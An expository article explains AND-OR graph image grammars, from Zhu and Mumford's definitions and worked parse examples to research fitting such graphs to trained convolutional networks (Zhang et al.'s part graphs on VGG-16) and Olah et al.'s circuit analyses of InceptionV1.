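# AND-OR graphs as a model of how deep networks build patterns from parts

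## What an AND-OR graph is

An AND-OR graph is a diagram that lists every permitted way to build a pattern out of parts. Some parts must occur together, such as the wheels and windows of a car seen from the side. Others are alternatives, such as spokes or a plain disc in a wheel. Each part can have smaller parts and alternatives, so the diagram has several levels, from a whole street scene down to short edges and small patches of pixels.

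Problem-solving programs were the first to use AND-OR graphs. Researchers in computer vision later adopted them as a grammar for images, much as a grammar of English lists the ways to build a sentence. A deep neural network learns to recognise cars from labelled examples, without a list of car parts. Some researchers nevertheless argue that an AND-OR graph describes well what such a network ends up computing, and they have fitted graphs to trained networks. Others generate training data from a grammar to see whether a network recovers it. Judging this work requires the exact definitions, which involve much more than the idea that wholes have parts.

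### Nodes, links and parses

The standard definitions come from Zhu and Mumford (2006), in *A Stochastic Grammar of Images*, a monograph of about a hundred pages. Their graph has nodes of three kinds. An AND-node stands for a whole that consists of all its children. Its rule has the form

A → BCD

which reads: to build an A, build a B, a C and a D. An OR-node stands for a choice, and its rule has the form

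B → E | F

so that either an E or an F will serve as a B. A terminal node has no children. A program matches it directly against the image, for instance by comparing a small template with a patch of pixels.

The children of an AND-node are also linked to each other. Zhu and Mumford draw these links horizontally to distinguish them from the vertical arrows that run from wholes to parts. Each link specifies a relation, such as relative position or size. A grammar of sentences mostly doesn't need these links, because words come in a line and a rule only has to list them in order. The parts of an image have no such order, so a list of parts isn't enough to define a car, since a heap of wheels and windows could match it. The relations in the monograph range from bonds between adjoining line segments, to joints, such as the hinge shared by the two hands of a clock, to relations between whole objects,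 such as one supporting or hiding another.

A toy graph for a car, small enough to calculate with later, looks like this:

- car → side view | front view
- side view → wheel, window (with a link for their relative position)
- wheel → spoked | plain
- window → tinted | clear

The front view has its own parts, which do not matter yet. A more complete graph would add a second wheel, doors and a roof line.

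Choosing one child at every OR-node reached from the root reduces an AND-OR graph to a parse graph, which is the interpretation of one image. For one photograph, the parse graph might run from car to side view, and from there to a spoked wheel linked to a clear window. Different choices give the parse graph for another photograph. The terminal nodes of a parse graph, with the links they inherit from the nodes above, form a configuration, a flat layout of pieces in the image. The set of all configurations that an AND-OR graph permits is its language, a term from formal grammar. Zhu and Mumford define an object category as this set together with the probability of each member.

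A node can have more than one parent, so cars and trucks can share a wheel node. One parse can also use a shared node twice, as a bicycle does with its wheels. A parse of an image can stop early, whereas a parse of a sentence has to go down to the words. For example, a face close to the camera breaks up into eyes, nose and mouth, but if the face is too distant for these parts to be visible, its AND-node may end in a template for the whole face.

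Why should a wheel count as a part, and the left half of a wheel plus a bit of road not? The monograph's answer is statistical. Two pieces A and B of a signal belong together if they turn up together more often than chance would bring them, and the strength of the bond, in bits, is

log₂ [ p(A and B) / (p(A) · p(B)) ].

Suppose a vertical edge appears in one patch out of 100, a horizontal edge also appears in one out of 100, and the two appear together, touching, in one out of 200. If the edges were independent, they would meet in only one patch out of 10,000. They meet 50 times as often as they would by chance, which gives a bond of about 5.6 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 50) and makes their junction a good candidate for a part. Repeating this step on the new parts builds a hierarchy.

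The statistics do not always determine a single hierarchy. A square consists of two pairs of parallel lines, but also of four right-angled corners. Both pairs and corners are common, reusable parts, and both parses are valid, so even someone who knows everything about squares has two different graphs for them. Zhu and Mumford suggest permanently fixing one parse as the preferred one. For the rest of the monograph, they assume that parts do not overlap, mainly because this makes the algorithms far simpler.

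### Few nodes, many configurations

An AND-OR graph can represent many configurations with few nodes. *Unsupervised Structure Learning of Stochastic And-Or Grammars* (Tu, Pavlovskaia and Zhu, 2013) restates the definitions so that they cover text and sequences of human actions as well as images. Its illustration has one AND-node over three OR-nodes, which offer 3, 2 and 4 alternatives. The choices are independent, so there are 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 configurations but only 3 + 2 + 4 = 9 terminal nodes. Adding one alternative to the OR-node that has two raises the number of terminal nodes from 9 to 10 and the number of configurations from 24 to 36.

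As levels are added, the number of configurations grows much faster than the number of terminal nodes. Zhu and Mumford count the configurations of a root AND-node with three OR-children. Each OR-child offers three AND-nodes, and each of those has three OR-children with three terminal nodes apiece. Each lower AND-node has 3³ = 27 configurations, so an OR-node above three of them has 81, and the root has 81³ = 531,441, all from 81 terminal nodes (though some configurations may coincide). A system that stored a template for each configuration would need about half a million of them and, worse, a training example for each.

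The graph saves space by assuming that the alternatives for different parts combine freely. An OR-node permits each alternative wherever it permits the others, so the small graph allows all 24 combinations even if only six ever occur. Tu and colleagues' learning method tests this assumption. For each new group of nodes it considers, their program counts how often each combination of alternatives occurs, and in what surroundings. Adding the group raises the likelihood of the data most when each alternative occurs in the same proportion regardless of the other alternatives chosen and what surrounds the group. If spoked wheels came only with tinted windows, choosing wheels and windows independently would describe cars badly, and the graph would need either a relation that rules out the wrong pairs or a different division into parts.

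### Where the graph came from

AND/OR trees began as a tool for problem solving. Suppose you can solve a problem P by solving both Q and R, or by solving S alone, and you can solve Q by solving either T or U. A program searches the tree of these options for a set of subproblems that is enough to solve P. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, used such graphs in his 1984 book on heuristic search. Zhu and Mumford warn in a footnote that their own purpose is very different, but the mathematics is similar. If we replace "solve" with "build", the tree becomes a grammar. A restricted kind of AND/OR graph is equivalent to a context-free grammar, in which a rule can expand a symbol regardless of its neighbours.

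Vision researchers tried grammars early. In *Structured Generative Models for Scene Understanding*, Williams (2023) traces the goal of reconstructing a scene from its image to 1960s programs that interpreted pictures of blocks. He also names two systems from 1978. Hanson and Riseman's VISIONS worked at several levels, such as surfaces and objects, and a program by Ohta, Kanade and Sakai handled outdoor scenes. K. S. Fu and his students developed the formal theory under the name syntactic pattern recognition. One of Fu's diagrams parses a scene of blocks into objects and faces, with horizontal links for support and adjacency, and Zhu and Mumford call it exactly the sort of parse graph they want.

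Then the work stalled for about 25 years. Computers had very little memory (Kanade recalled having 64K to work with), and nobody had a way to store knowledge about thousands of kinds of object. Zhu and Mumford say the most obvious obstacle was at the bottom of the hierarchy, and they and others call it the semantic gap. A grammar operates on symbols such as "edge" or "corner", and no program of the time could reliably compute those symbols from raw pixels. A parser that receives wrong symbols returns a wrong parse, however good its rules. Fu's school therefore applied its grammars mostly to simple things, such as diagrams and the outlines of chromosomes, and the field turned to methods that learn from the overall appearance of an image without using these symbols.

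The 2006 monograph was an attempt to revive the programme. The goals were a single representation for every kind of object, procedures that work the same way at every node, learning from a few dozen examples per category, and a dictionary of small image elements (edges, bars, junctions) to connect the lowest symbols to pixels. The results were promising but small in scale. One case study, on clothing, began with 50 photographs of college students sitting in good light against a plain background. An artist drew the outlines, and the researchers built the graph by hand. By then, a research institute that Zhu founded had annotated over 500,000 images and video frames. The monograph reports no significant work on learning the hierarchy itself from data. It shows that AND-OR graphs can describe images once people have supplied the parts, but not whether a machine can find those parts.

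Tu and colleagues later took up that problem. Their program starts from a grammar that only lists every training example as a separate alternative, then adds groups of AND-nodes and OR-nodes as long as doing so shortens the grammar without making it fit the data much worse. By then, the field was moving toward deep networks. Williams, who argues for structured models, grants that deep networks have become the dominant method for detecting objects and outlining them in images. They avoid the semantic gap because they learn directly from pixels and need no hand-made symbols, but whether they do this by forming parts of their own is a separate question.

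### The probability of a parse graph

An AND-OR graph as described so far only separates what is permitted from what is not. Most images permit several parses, so a program also has to know which is more probable. Zhu and Mumford give a parse graph pg the probability

p(pg) = (1/Z) · exp(−E(pg)),

where E is an energy, a total cost: the lower the energy, the more probable the parse. The constant Z is the sum of exp(−E) over every parse graph that the AND-OR graph contains, and it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The energy has three terms:

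E(pg) = Σ λᵥ(ω(v)) + Σ λₜ(α(t)) + Σ λᵢⱼ(vᵢ, vⱼ, γᵢⱼ, ρᵢⱼ).

The sum over v covers the OR-nodes in the parse and penalizes rare choices, where ω(v) is the child chosen at v. The sum over t covers the AND-nodes and terminal nodes and penalizes an odd appearance, where α(t) is the node's position, size, contrast and so on. The last sum covers the links and penalizes parts that fit together badly, where γᵢⱼ describes the join (the point of a hinge, say) and ρᵢⱼ measures how compatible the two parts are.

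If a fraction h of the training parses choose a certain child at an OR-node, the cost of that child is −log h. Suppose 60% of the cars in a training set appear from the side and a quarter of the wheels have spokes. The costs of these two choices are 0.51 and 1.39, which sum to 1.90, and exp(−1.90) is 0.15, the same as 0.6 × 0.25. With the OR-term alone, the probability of a parse is therefore the product of the frequencies of its choices. Linguists had long used this model, which they called a stochastic context-free grammar.

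The other two terms have no such shortcut. A program has to draw synthetic objects from the current model, compare their statistics with those of the training set, adjust the two terms and draw again. The monograph reproduces an experiment with clocks that shows how much the links contribute. Clocks drawn from the OR-term alone, which captures only how often each part occurs, had the right components (hands, numerals, a frame) in the wrong places. The researchers then added relations one at a time: the relative positions of the parts, their relative sizes, the hinge between the hands, and the containment of one part in another. With each addition, the drawings looked more like clocks.

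### Working out one parse

To interpret an image I, a program looks for the parse graph that maximises p(I | pg) · p(pg), the probability of the image given the parse times the prior probability of the parse. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, and Z can be ignored because it is the same for every parse. Each node then has a score, where higher is better, and the parse's total score is the sum of its nodes' scores.

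For the toy car, let a program match the terminal templates against a photograph and obtain 2.0 for the spoked wheel, 0.5 for the plain wheel, 0.3 for the tinted window and 1.1 for the clear one. (These invented numbers already include the cost of choosing each alternative.) The window sits a little further forward than usual, which costs 0.4. Assume that side views and front views are equally common. The program works upwards from the bottom, adding at AND-nodes and taking the maximum at OR-nodes:

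| Node | Kind | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| wheel | OR | max(2.0, 0.5) | 2.0 |
| window | OR | max(0.3, 1.1) | 1.1 |
| side view | AND | 2.0 + 1.1 − 0.4 | 2.7 |
| front view | AND | the same steps on its own parts | 1.9 |
| car | OR | max(2.7, 1.9) | 2.7 |

The root's value is 2.7. The program then reads off the parse graph by going back down from the root and noting which child was chosen at each OR-node: side view, spoked wheel, clear window. This is dynamic programming, which solves each small problem once and reuses the answer. It saves almost no work here, since the side view has only four combinations to try. In the tree with 531,441 configurations, it visits each of 121 nodes once instead of trying every configuration.

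The two operations respond differently to a change in the evidence. Raising the plain wheel's score from 0.5 to 1.9 doesn't change the root's score, because a maximum depends only on the best alternative. Lowering the spoked wheel's score lowers the side view's score by the same amount, until at 1.2 the side view ties with the front view, and below that it loses. This kind of AND-node is less strict than a logical AND, because a strong score for one part can make up for a weak score for another.

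The shortcut depends on the relation lowering the score by the same amount whichever wheel and window the program picks. Suppose a spoked wheel and a clear window clash, so the relation lowers their score by 2.0 rather than 0.4. That pair now scores 1.1, while the spoked wheel with the tinted window scores 1.9, so the window that scores better on its own no longer belongs to the best side view. A program can handle this by keeping a separate score for each pair of choices, but the number of scores multiplies with every link, and links in the full framework may join distant nodes.

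The parser in the monograph keeps two lists for each node, one of hypotheses and one of accepted instances. Detectors propose parts from the pixels, then the program uses the graph to predict what else should be there and checks the prediction against the image. A greedy version always accepts the strongest hypothesis next, while a random version can also take back what it accepted. On a photograph of a partly hidden bicycle, the program first found the two wheels. It couldn't tell front from rear, so it tried frames facing both ways, kept the one that best matched the edges in the image, and filled in the hidden seat and handlebar from the graph. A parse can thus include parts that aren't visible, as long as the rest of the object supports them.

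### How a unit could play either role

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers of units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products, and passes on a value that depends on whether the sum exceeds a threshold. Training adjusts the weights and thresholds over many labelled examples until the last layer gives the right answers. In a convolutional network, for decades the usual kind for images, each unit receives input only from a small neighbourhood in the layer below, and the layer applies each set of weights at every position. Each set produces a channel, which is a map of where the pattern it detects occurs in the image. A unit gives the value of one channel at one position. Because its weights differ from place to place within the neighbourhood, a unit can respond most strongly to a wheel at the lower left together with a window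 at the upper right. It can therefore take account of how parts are arranged, as a horizontal link does.

A unit with two inputs, each either 0 or 1 and each with a weight of 1, can act as an AND or an OR depending on its threshold. Suppose the first input is 1 when a wheel is present and the second is 1 when a window is. Their sum is 0, 1 or 2. With a threshold of 1.5, the unit turns on only if both parts are present, which makes it an AND. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 makes it an OR, because either part is then enough. Training adjusts the threshold, so a unit can gradually change from one to the other.

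A unit with more than two inputs can also compute functions between AND and OR. If it has n inputs of weight 1, a threshold of k − 0.5 makes it active when at least k of them are active. This is OR when k = 1 and AND when k = n. With five inputs, k can also be 2, 3 or 4, which gives neither. Such a unit could detect a bicycle from its parts even if the seat is hidden. It could be called either a lenient AND or a demanding OR.

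Unequal weights mix the AND and OR roles further. If a unit's three inputs have weights 2, 1 and 1 and its threshold is 2.5, it fires only when the first input and at least one of the other two are active. This one unit acts as both an AND-node and the OR-node beneath it, so there is no reason to expect one unit for each node.

Some patterns require more than one layer. Suppose a car is defined as (wheel and window) or (headlamp and grille), and the mixed pairs, wheel with headlamp and window with grille, must not count. For a single unit with threshold t to detect a car, the weights of wheel and window must sum to more than t, and so must those of headlamp and grille, so the four weights total more than 2t. But to reject the mixed pairs, the weights in each must sum to at most t, so the same four weights total at most 2t. No choice of weights satisfies both conditions. Two AND units feeding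 an OR unit can detect the pattern, and they form a smaller version of the toy graph.

Real units take graded inputs, which makes AND and OR harder to tell apart. With a threshold of 1.5, a single input of 1.6 is enough to turn a unit on. The same unit may therefore act as an AND when its inputs are weak and as an OR when they are strong. Its role depends on both its weights and the range of input values it receives.

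Many convolutional networks also have a built-in OR operation called max pooling. It divides a channel into small blocks, often two positions by two, and passes on only the largest value in each. If the four values in a block are 0.1, 0.0, 2.0 and 0.3, the output is 2.0, and it would still be 2.0 if the pattern had appeared in another corner of the block. Max pooling is therefore an OR over positions, and it performs the same calculation as the wheel node in the worked parse. But it discards which position held the largest value, and a parse graph has to record that choice.

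In a network that alternates weighted sums with max pooling, the arithmetic resembles the parse of the toy car, with sums at one level and maxima at the next. Every network of this design has this resemblance, even an untrained one with random weights, so it is not evidence that training has produced parts.

To describe a trained network with an AND-OR graph is therefore to make three claims about what it learned. The first is that the network computes larger parts from smaller ones it has already computed, rather than from the pixels each time. The second is that some parts are required together in a suitable arrangement, so removing or misplacing one weakens the detection of the whole more than losing one clue among many would. The third is that some parts are interchangeable, so later layers carry on in the same way whether a spoked or a plain wheel has filled the wheel's place. A network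 could recognise cars very well without any of this, for instance by adding up faint evidence from hundreds of small patches anywhere in the image.

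## The view that a trained network already holds parts a graph can index

Quanshi Zhang, Ying Nian Wu, Song-Chun Zhu (co-author of the 2006 monograph) and several colleagues argued that a network trained to recognize horses learns to detect parts such as heads and legs without labels for them, and that an AND-OR graph can index these parts. The graph does not change the network's weights. It lists which units respond to a horse's head, where they lie relative to each other, and how this differs between front and side views. If they are right, training supplies the symbols that the early grammars lacked, and people only have to say what the symbols mean.

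### Four levels on top of VGG-16

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Growing Interpretable Part Graphs on ConvNets via Multi-Shot Learning*, built their graph on VGG-16, a convolutional network that had already learned to classify objects from 1.3 million photographs. For each kind of animal, they trained the network a little further to separate that animal from background, then fixed its weights. They also cropped every photograph to the animal, so the graph only had to find the part within it. One graph describes one part, such as a sheep's head, at four levels:

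- The semantic part is an OR-node at the top. Its children are the different looks a sheep's head can have.
- Each part template is an AND-node for one of these looks, such as a black head from the front or a white head from the side.
- Each latent pattern is an OR-node for a small region, such as a corner of the nose. Some latent patterns cover the surroundings instead, such as the neck.
- The terminal nodes are units of the network. The units under one latent pattern all belong to the same channel, in a square that covers about 75 by 75 pixels of the image.

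Selecting one of a latent pattern's units therefore means selecting a position, so the graph can handle a nose that sits slightly higher in one photograph than in another.

Parsing an image uses the same sums and maxima as parsing the toy car. Each unit first gets a score with three terms. The response term is 1.5 times the unit's normalised activation, or −4.5 if the unit is inactive. The position term subtracts a third of the squared distance between the unit and the usual position of its latent pattern. The last term compares the unit's position with those of the 15 nearest latent patterns in the next layer up, and subtracts more the further their spacing is from usual. Because this term depends on positions in the layer above, the program settles the higher layers before the lower ones.

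A latent pattern then takes the score of its best unit:

S(pattern) = max S(unit).

A template adds up its latent patterns, and the program places it wherever the total is highest:

S(template) = max Σ [ S(pattern) + fit(pattern) ].

Here each latent pattern implies a position for the centre of the head, and "fit" is a penalty for the gap between that position and the one the program tries. The penalty grows with the square of the gap up to 37 pixels and then stays constant. Finally, the semantic part takes the score of its best template:

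S(part) = max S(template).

The resulting parse graph consists of one template, its position in the image and one unit for each of its latent patterns.

### Choosing the latent patterns

People supply the upper two levels. A person draws a box around the part in 3 to 12 photographs and says which template each one shows. The program's task is to find latent patterns for each template, which means choosing a channel and a usual position for each. It lists all the candidates in the last nine of VGG-16's 13 convolutional layers and scores each of them:

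Score = A + 5 · (R + P − 0.4 · ‖Δ‖²).

A is the average, over the few annotated photographs, of the pattern's own score plus its fit to the true position of the part. R and P are the chosen unit's response and position terms, each averaged over all photographs of the animal, with or without a box. Δ is the average displacement from the pattern to the centre of the part, so the last term favours patterns close to that centre.

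The unannotated photographs help rule out coincidental matches. A unit that happens to respond to a twig beside the head in all three annotated photographs would get a high A but a low R across the rest. The program removes near-duplicates (patterns in the same channel at almost the same position) and keeps the highest-scoring candidates in each layer. The cut-off depends on how steeply the ranked scores fall.

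### Finding heads from three examples

Zhang and colleagues tested the graphs on six kinds of animal from the PASCAL VOC Part dataset: birds, cats, cows, dogs, horses and sheep. Each part had three templates, with one or four annotated photographs per template. A prediction counted as correct if its centre fell inside the true box. They compared the graphs with methods that included older models of deformable parts, which don't use a deep network's features, and Fast R-CNN, a detector built by retraining VGG-16 on the same boxes.

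| Part | Annotations | AND-OR graph | Best older part model | Fast R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 3 | 73.0% | 35.3% | 32.7% |
| Head | 12 | 75.1% | 35.3% | 54.5% |
| Torso | 3 | 87.7% | 68.6% | 66.9% |
| Torso | 12 | 88.5% | 68.4% | 78.4% |

Nine annotations beyond the first three raised the graph's accuracy on heads by only 2.1 percentage points, while Fast R-CNN gained 21.8. Zhang and colleagues conclude that three annotations had already roughly located the relevant units, and that adding templates would help more than adding boxes to existing ones. This is their best evidence that the parts were there beforehand. A few examples are enough to find an existing detector, and more examples of the same look are then mostly redundant, whereas a method that has to learn what a head looks like should keep improving with more examples.

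Their other results are more mixed. On a dataset of 11,800 bird photographs, they measured the distance between the predicted and true centres of the forehead as a fraction of the bird's diagonal. Going from 3 to 12 annotations cut this distance by about a third, from 0.1115 to 0.0758, so the extra annotations still added a fair amount. The lead over Fast R-CNN also shrinks on a stricter test, which requires the overlap of the predicted and true boxes to be at least half of their combined area. The graph passed this test on 29.2% of PASCAL heads with 3 annotations, against 15.5% for Fast R-CNN, but with 12 the figures were 34.6% and 31.3%. The lead shrinks partly because the graph gives every box of a template the same size, so it locates the centre of a head much better than its outline.

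### Separating the parts mixed in one channel

In the work described so far, human-drawn boxes guided the choice of latent patterns, so the graph might contain only what people asked for. *Interpreting CNN Knowledge Via An Explanatory Graph* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2017) removed the boxes from this step. It started from the observation that one channel in a high layer usually responds to several parts. A channel might respond to both the head and the neck of a horse, for example, so we can't tell from its activation alone which of them is present. The explanatory graph gives each of these parts its own node.

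*Explanatory Graphs for CNNs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) presents the fuller version. It treats the map of one channel as a scatter of points, denser where the response is stronger. The researchers model the scatter as a mixture of clusters, one for each node, plus a dummy node for noise. For VGG-16, they set the number of nodes by hand at 20 or 40 per channel, depending on the layer.

The expected position of a node depends on up to 15 nodes in the layer above. Let μ be the usual position of a node V, μ′ the usual position of a linked node V′ in the layer above, and p′ the position where the program has found V′ in the current image. V′ then predicts that V will be at

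μ − μ′ + p′.

If the head node is 20 pixels to the left of its usual position, the predicted position of the ear also shifts 20 pixels to the left. Each prediction is a bell curve centered on the predicted position, and the program combines the 15 curves by multiplying them and taking the fifteenth root. The program starts at the highest layer and works down. In each layer, it alternates for 20 rounds between assigning responses to nodes and adjusting the nodes' usual positions and links. Responses that don't stay at a steady distance from any node in the layer above mostly go to the dummy node, and the researchers regard these as background or texture.

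Researchers tested whether a node always marks the same part by measuring how much its distance from a bird's head, back and tail varied between photographs. For VGG-16, the standard deviation averaged 0.0638 of the image's diagonal for nodes and 0.1398 for raw channels. Nodes also varied less than raw channels in two deeper networks (ResNet-50 and ResNet-152) and in the encoder of a generative model. But the procedure selects nodes with steady positions and then searches for them near their expected locations, whereas a raw channel's strongest response can be anywhere in the image. Some of the improvement would therefore appear even if the nodes didn't correspond to real parts.

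Zhang and colleagues took the nodes of the explanatory graph as latent patterns and used three labeled boxes only to identify which of them belong to a head. On 30 kinds of animal from ImageNet, the average error in locating heads was 0.1250, against 0.1344 for the earlier part graph, in which boxes had guided the choice of patterns from the start. On PASCAL the errors were nearly equal, at 0.1765 and 0.1767. Part labels therefore did not measurably improve the search for patterns, as one would expect if the network had formed the patterns without them.

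### Growing the graph by asking people

If the network holds more looks of a head than a person thought to annotate, the graph should show where it falls short. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Mining Object Parts from CNNs via Active Question-Answering*, turned this into a procedure. A program applies the current graph to every unannotated photograph, selects one and shows a person the template and position it has found. The person has five possible answers:

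1. The result is correct.
2. The template is right but the position is wrong.
3. Both are wrong.
4. The part has a look that the graph lacks.
5. The part isn't in the photograph.

After answers 2, 3 and 4, the person also draws a box. The program uses the box to reselect latent patterns for an existing template or, after answer 4, to add a new template.

To select the next photograph, the program estimates how much a box on each candidate would improve the graph's scores on all the other photographs. It predicts that another photograph's improvement will be proportional to exp(−4 · dist), where dist is 1 minus the similarity of the two photographs' activations in the top convolutional layer. A photograph with the same activations would gain the full amount, and one at a distance of 0.5 would gain about 14% of it. An animal in a rare pose scores badly, but few others resemble it, so the program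 tends to select common poses first.

This selection saved a lot of work on the bird photographs. With 10 boxes and 28 questions, the graph had an error of 0.0626. Without questions, it had an error of 0.1084 with 20 boxes on randomly chosen photographs, and Fast R-CNN had 0.1989 with 60 boxes. The results were closer on the 30 ImageNet animals. With 10 boxes, the graph's error was 0.1126, slightly worse than Fast R-CNN's 0.1045 with 30, but with 20 boxes the graph did better.

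In a longer account, *Mining Interpretable AOG Representations from Convolutional Networks via Active Question Answering*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2018) attribute this efficiency to the network's earlier training. The network learned the latent patterns from many photographs of whole animals, so a box around one tiger's head picks out patterns that fit tigers' heads in general.

### What the OR-nodes and AND-nodes stand for

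The experiments are good evidence that the middle layers of an image classifier carry information about where parts are, and that a program can read it out with few examples. Modeling the network as an AND-OR graph involves stronger claims about alternatives, arrangements and hierarchy, and each claim depends on what the nodes stand for.

Human annotators chose the alternatives at the top OR-node. They grouped front and side views of a head as versions of the same thing, and nobody tested whether VGG-16 does too. The annotators had no training, and Zhang and colleagues note that the difference between two templates was often so vague that a box could have gone to either. They defend relying on people by arguing that no reliable method can tell meaningful parts from other ways of dividing up an object without supervision. An abdomen, for instance, has no outline to mark where it ends. This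 is a fair answer, and it recalls the square with two valid parses, but it means that the top OR-node is evidence about the annotators' judgement.

The number of templates is another reason for caution. In the question-answering experiments on PASCAL, a graph had on average 3.15 templates after 5 boxes and 15.83 after 30, and each additional five boxes added two or three. By the end, there was about one template for every two boxes. An OR-node that grows at this rate is close to a list of examples, which is what an AND-OR graph is supposed to avoid.

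The lower OR-nodes don't help here, because they choose between positions of one pattern. Max pooling also does this in any network that uses it, trained or not. Accepting either a spoked or a plain wheel would require a node that chooses between different patterns, and the lower levels of these graphs have none.

The AND-nodes are also much looser than the name suggests. In the 2017 graphs, a template had 4,576 latent patterns on average, each with 136 candidate units. If the patterns contributed equally, losing one would change the template's score by about 0.02%. The formulas also limit the damage from any one pattern, since an inactive unit incurs a fixed penalty of 4.5 and the penalty for misfit stops growing at 37 pixels. The template therefore combines thousands of weak clues about where the head is, and some of them come from outside the head, such as from the neck. A network that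 accumulated faint local evidence would probably support a graph like this just as well as a network that required a nose and two ears in the right places.

The part graph places latent patterns from nine layers side by side under one template, so it doesn't specify which patterns the network builds from which others. The explanatory graph does link nodes in neighbouring layers, but the program derives those links from activations and positions, without using the weights. It can link a beak node to an eye node simply because both are on the same head, even if neither contributes to the other's activation.

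These papers also lack a baseline that uses the same graph on a network with random weights, which would show how much of the success is due to the graph and the unannotated photographs rather than to the network's training. There is some reason to think this share isn't small. In *Mining Deep And-Or Object Structures via Cost-Sensitive Question-Answer-Based Active Annotations*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2017) built a nine-layer AND-OR graph on hand-designed image features, without a trained network. They report that it too outperformed its baselines, with parts labelled on only 3 to 10 objects per category.

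### Locating a part and using it

Reading a part from a network's activations, which researchers call decoding, shows that the information is available at that layer, but not that the classifier uses it. For example, a graph might find the ears of horses perfectly from the activations of VGG-16 while the classifier recognises horses by the outline of the back and the grass below, and later layers give the ear units almost no weight. Ears could still be detectable in the activations because the network uses the same edges and curves for some other purpose. Testing whether the classifier uses the ears would require changing the activations of the ear units and checking whether the network's output changes.

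Zhang and colleagues came close to such an experiment. They kept only the activations that belonged to the top 10% of nodes in the explanatory graph and set the rest to zero. From these, a separate network that reconstructs images from activations produced a recognisable animal without most of the background. The paper doesn't report passing the same activations to the remaining layers of the classifier, which would have shown whether these parts are enough to recognise the animal. The other tests in the series all measure how well a graph locates or marks parts.

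A comparison in the same paper suggests that the parts a network holds differ from the parts it uses. Grad-CAM traces gradients back from the output to estimate which regions of an image affect the classification. Its maps concentrate on the most distinctive parts of an animal, whereas the nodes of the explanatory graph cover the whole animal fairly evenly. Zhang and colleagues present this even coverage as a strength, which it is for a catalogue of parts. But if Grad-CAM is roughly right, many of the nodes have little effect on the network's decision.

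The researchers don't explicitly claim otherwise. They call the explanatory graph "just a rough representation of CNN knowledge" and admit that it doesn't separate textures well. They also cite their own finding that classifiers often rely on unreliable context, such as a network that used features of the hair to decide whether a person was smiling. Much of their motivation was practical. Teaching a robot to grasp the handle of a cup from a few examples requires finding the handle, whether or not a cup classifier depends on it.

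The group's next projects dealt more directly with how a network uses parts. Zhang and colleagues list a network whose middle-layer channels represent object parts, and a tree that describes how such a network uses those parts to classify. The part graphs had left open whether a classifier relies on the parts. The tree addresses this question, but for a network whose training objective pushes its channels towards parts, so it cannot show whether ordinary training, as in VGG-16, leads a classifier to rely on them. The group later measured how combinations of input variables affect the output, which doesn't require naming parts.

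## The view that connections between units assemble parts and merge alternatives

The part graphs of Zhang and colleagues record where units respond, but leave out the weights through which one unit influences another. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI started from the weights. In *Zoom In* (2020), they made three claims, which they called speculative. The first is that networks consist of meaningful features, each of which is a direction in the activations of one layer and often a single unit. The second is that weights connect these features into circuits, and that people can read an algorithm off a circuit's weights. The third is that similar features and circuits form in different networks.

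Olah and colleagues take their examples from InceptionV1, a convolutional network that classifies ImageNet photographs. According to Distill, the online journal that published the essay and its sequels, the network has around 10,000 neurons, counting each channel as one neuron. They mention that some circuits implement AND, OR or XOR over high-level visual features. But they write about circuits and unions, and they don't interpret these as pieces of an AND-OR graph.

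### Windows above wheels

A unit in mixed4c, a middle layer of InceptionV1, responds to cars. To find out how, researchers examined the unit's weights from the layer below. The three largest connections come from units that respond to wheels, windows and car bodies, as Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) recount in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*.

Each of these connections is a small grid of weights, with one weight for each relative position of the two units. Windows excite the car unit when they appear at the top of its neighbourhood, and wheels excite it when they appear at the bottom, so the grids serve the same function as the horizontal link in the toy graph.

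Suppose the earlier wheel-and-window unit, with its threshold of 1.5, counts a window only at the top and a wheel only at the bottom. An upright car gives a sum of 2 and turns the unit on, while an upside-down car gives 0 and doesn't. The weights are enough to show that arrangement matters, but whether both parts have to be present also depends on the threshold and on how strongly wheels and windows usually activate their units. *Zoom In* doesn't report a test with one part missing.

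The essay's simplest circuit, for curves, shows the same kind of assembly on a smaller scale. In layer mixed3b, a curve detector receives input from less sophisticated curve detectors in the layer before. The 5-by-5 grid of weights from an early detector with the same orientation contains a curve of strong positive weights, surrounded by small negative or zero weights. The later unit adds up the evidence, from each point along this curve, for a short piece of curve that runs in the right direction. Early detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights along the whole curve. Because the sum has many terms, the unit is closer to a lenient AND, which needs k of its n inputs, than to a strict AND, which needs every piece.

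The car circuit also shows why units and nodes don't match one to one. In the layer after mixed4c, the network spreads the car feature over several units that mainly respond to dogs, rather than building another pure car detector. Olah and colleagues call this superposition. A graph could still have a car node at that layer, but no single unit would correspond to it.

### Two pathways for a dog's head

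ImageNet has over a hundred breeds of dog, and InceptionV1 devotes many units to them. One four-layer circuit recognises a dog's head whether it faces left or right. Two mirrored pathways, one for each direction, run side by side over three layers. At each step, units in one pathway inhibit their counterparts in the other. The pathways then converge on units that respond to a head facing either way. Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases".

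Within each pathway, position matters as it does in the car circuit. For example, units for a head with a neck respond to the head only on the side where it belongs for the direction that pathway detects. The step that merges the pathways also depends on position. Left-facing and right-facing heads excite the merged unit over regions that extend from the centre in different directions, so that the snouts end up at the same point.

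In the notation of an AND-OR graph, the circuit is

- dog head → left-facing head | right-facing head

with an AND-node for each direction, made of parts in a suitable arrangement. It is a better example of an OR-node than the lower levels of Zhang and colleagues' part graphs, which chose only between positions of one pattern. Here the network first detects two different patterns and then passes them on as one.

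The mutual inhibition makes the merger differ from a plain OR. Let L and R be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head. Suppose that each pathway subtracts the other's evidence and replaces a negative result with zero, and that the merged unit adds up the two results:

head = max(0, L − R) + max(0, R − L).

If either L or R is 2 and the other is 0, the merged unit gets 2. If both are 2, it gets 0, as an XOR would. Olah and colleagues note that the real circuit has some XOR-like properties. If inhibition were half as strong, two heads of 2 would give 1 + 1 = 2, which is also the maximum that an OR-node in a parse would take. The real unit's behaviour therefore depends on how strong the inhibition is.

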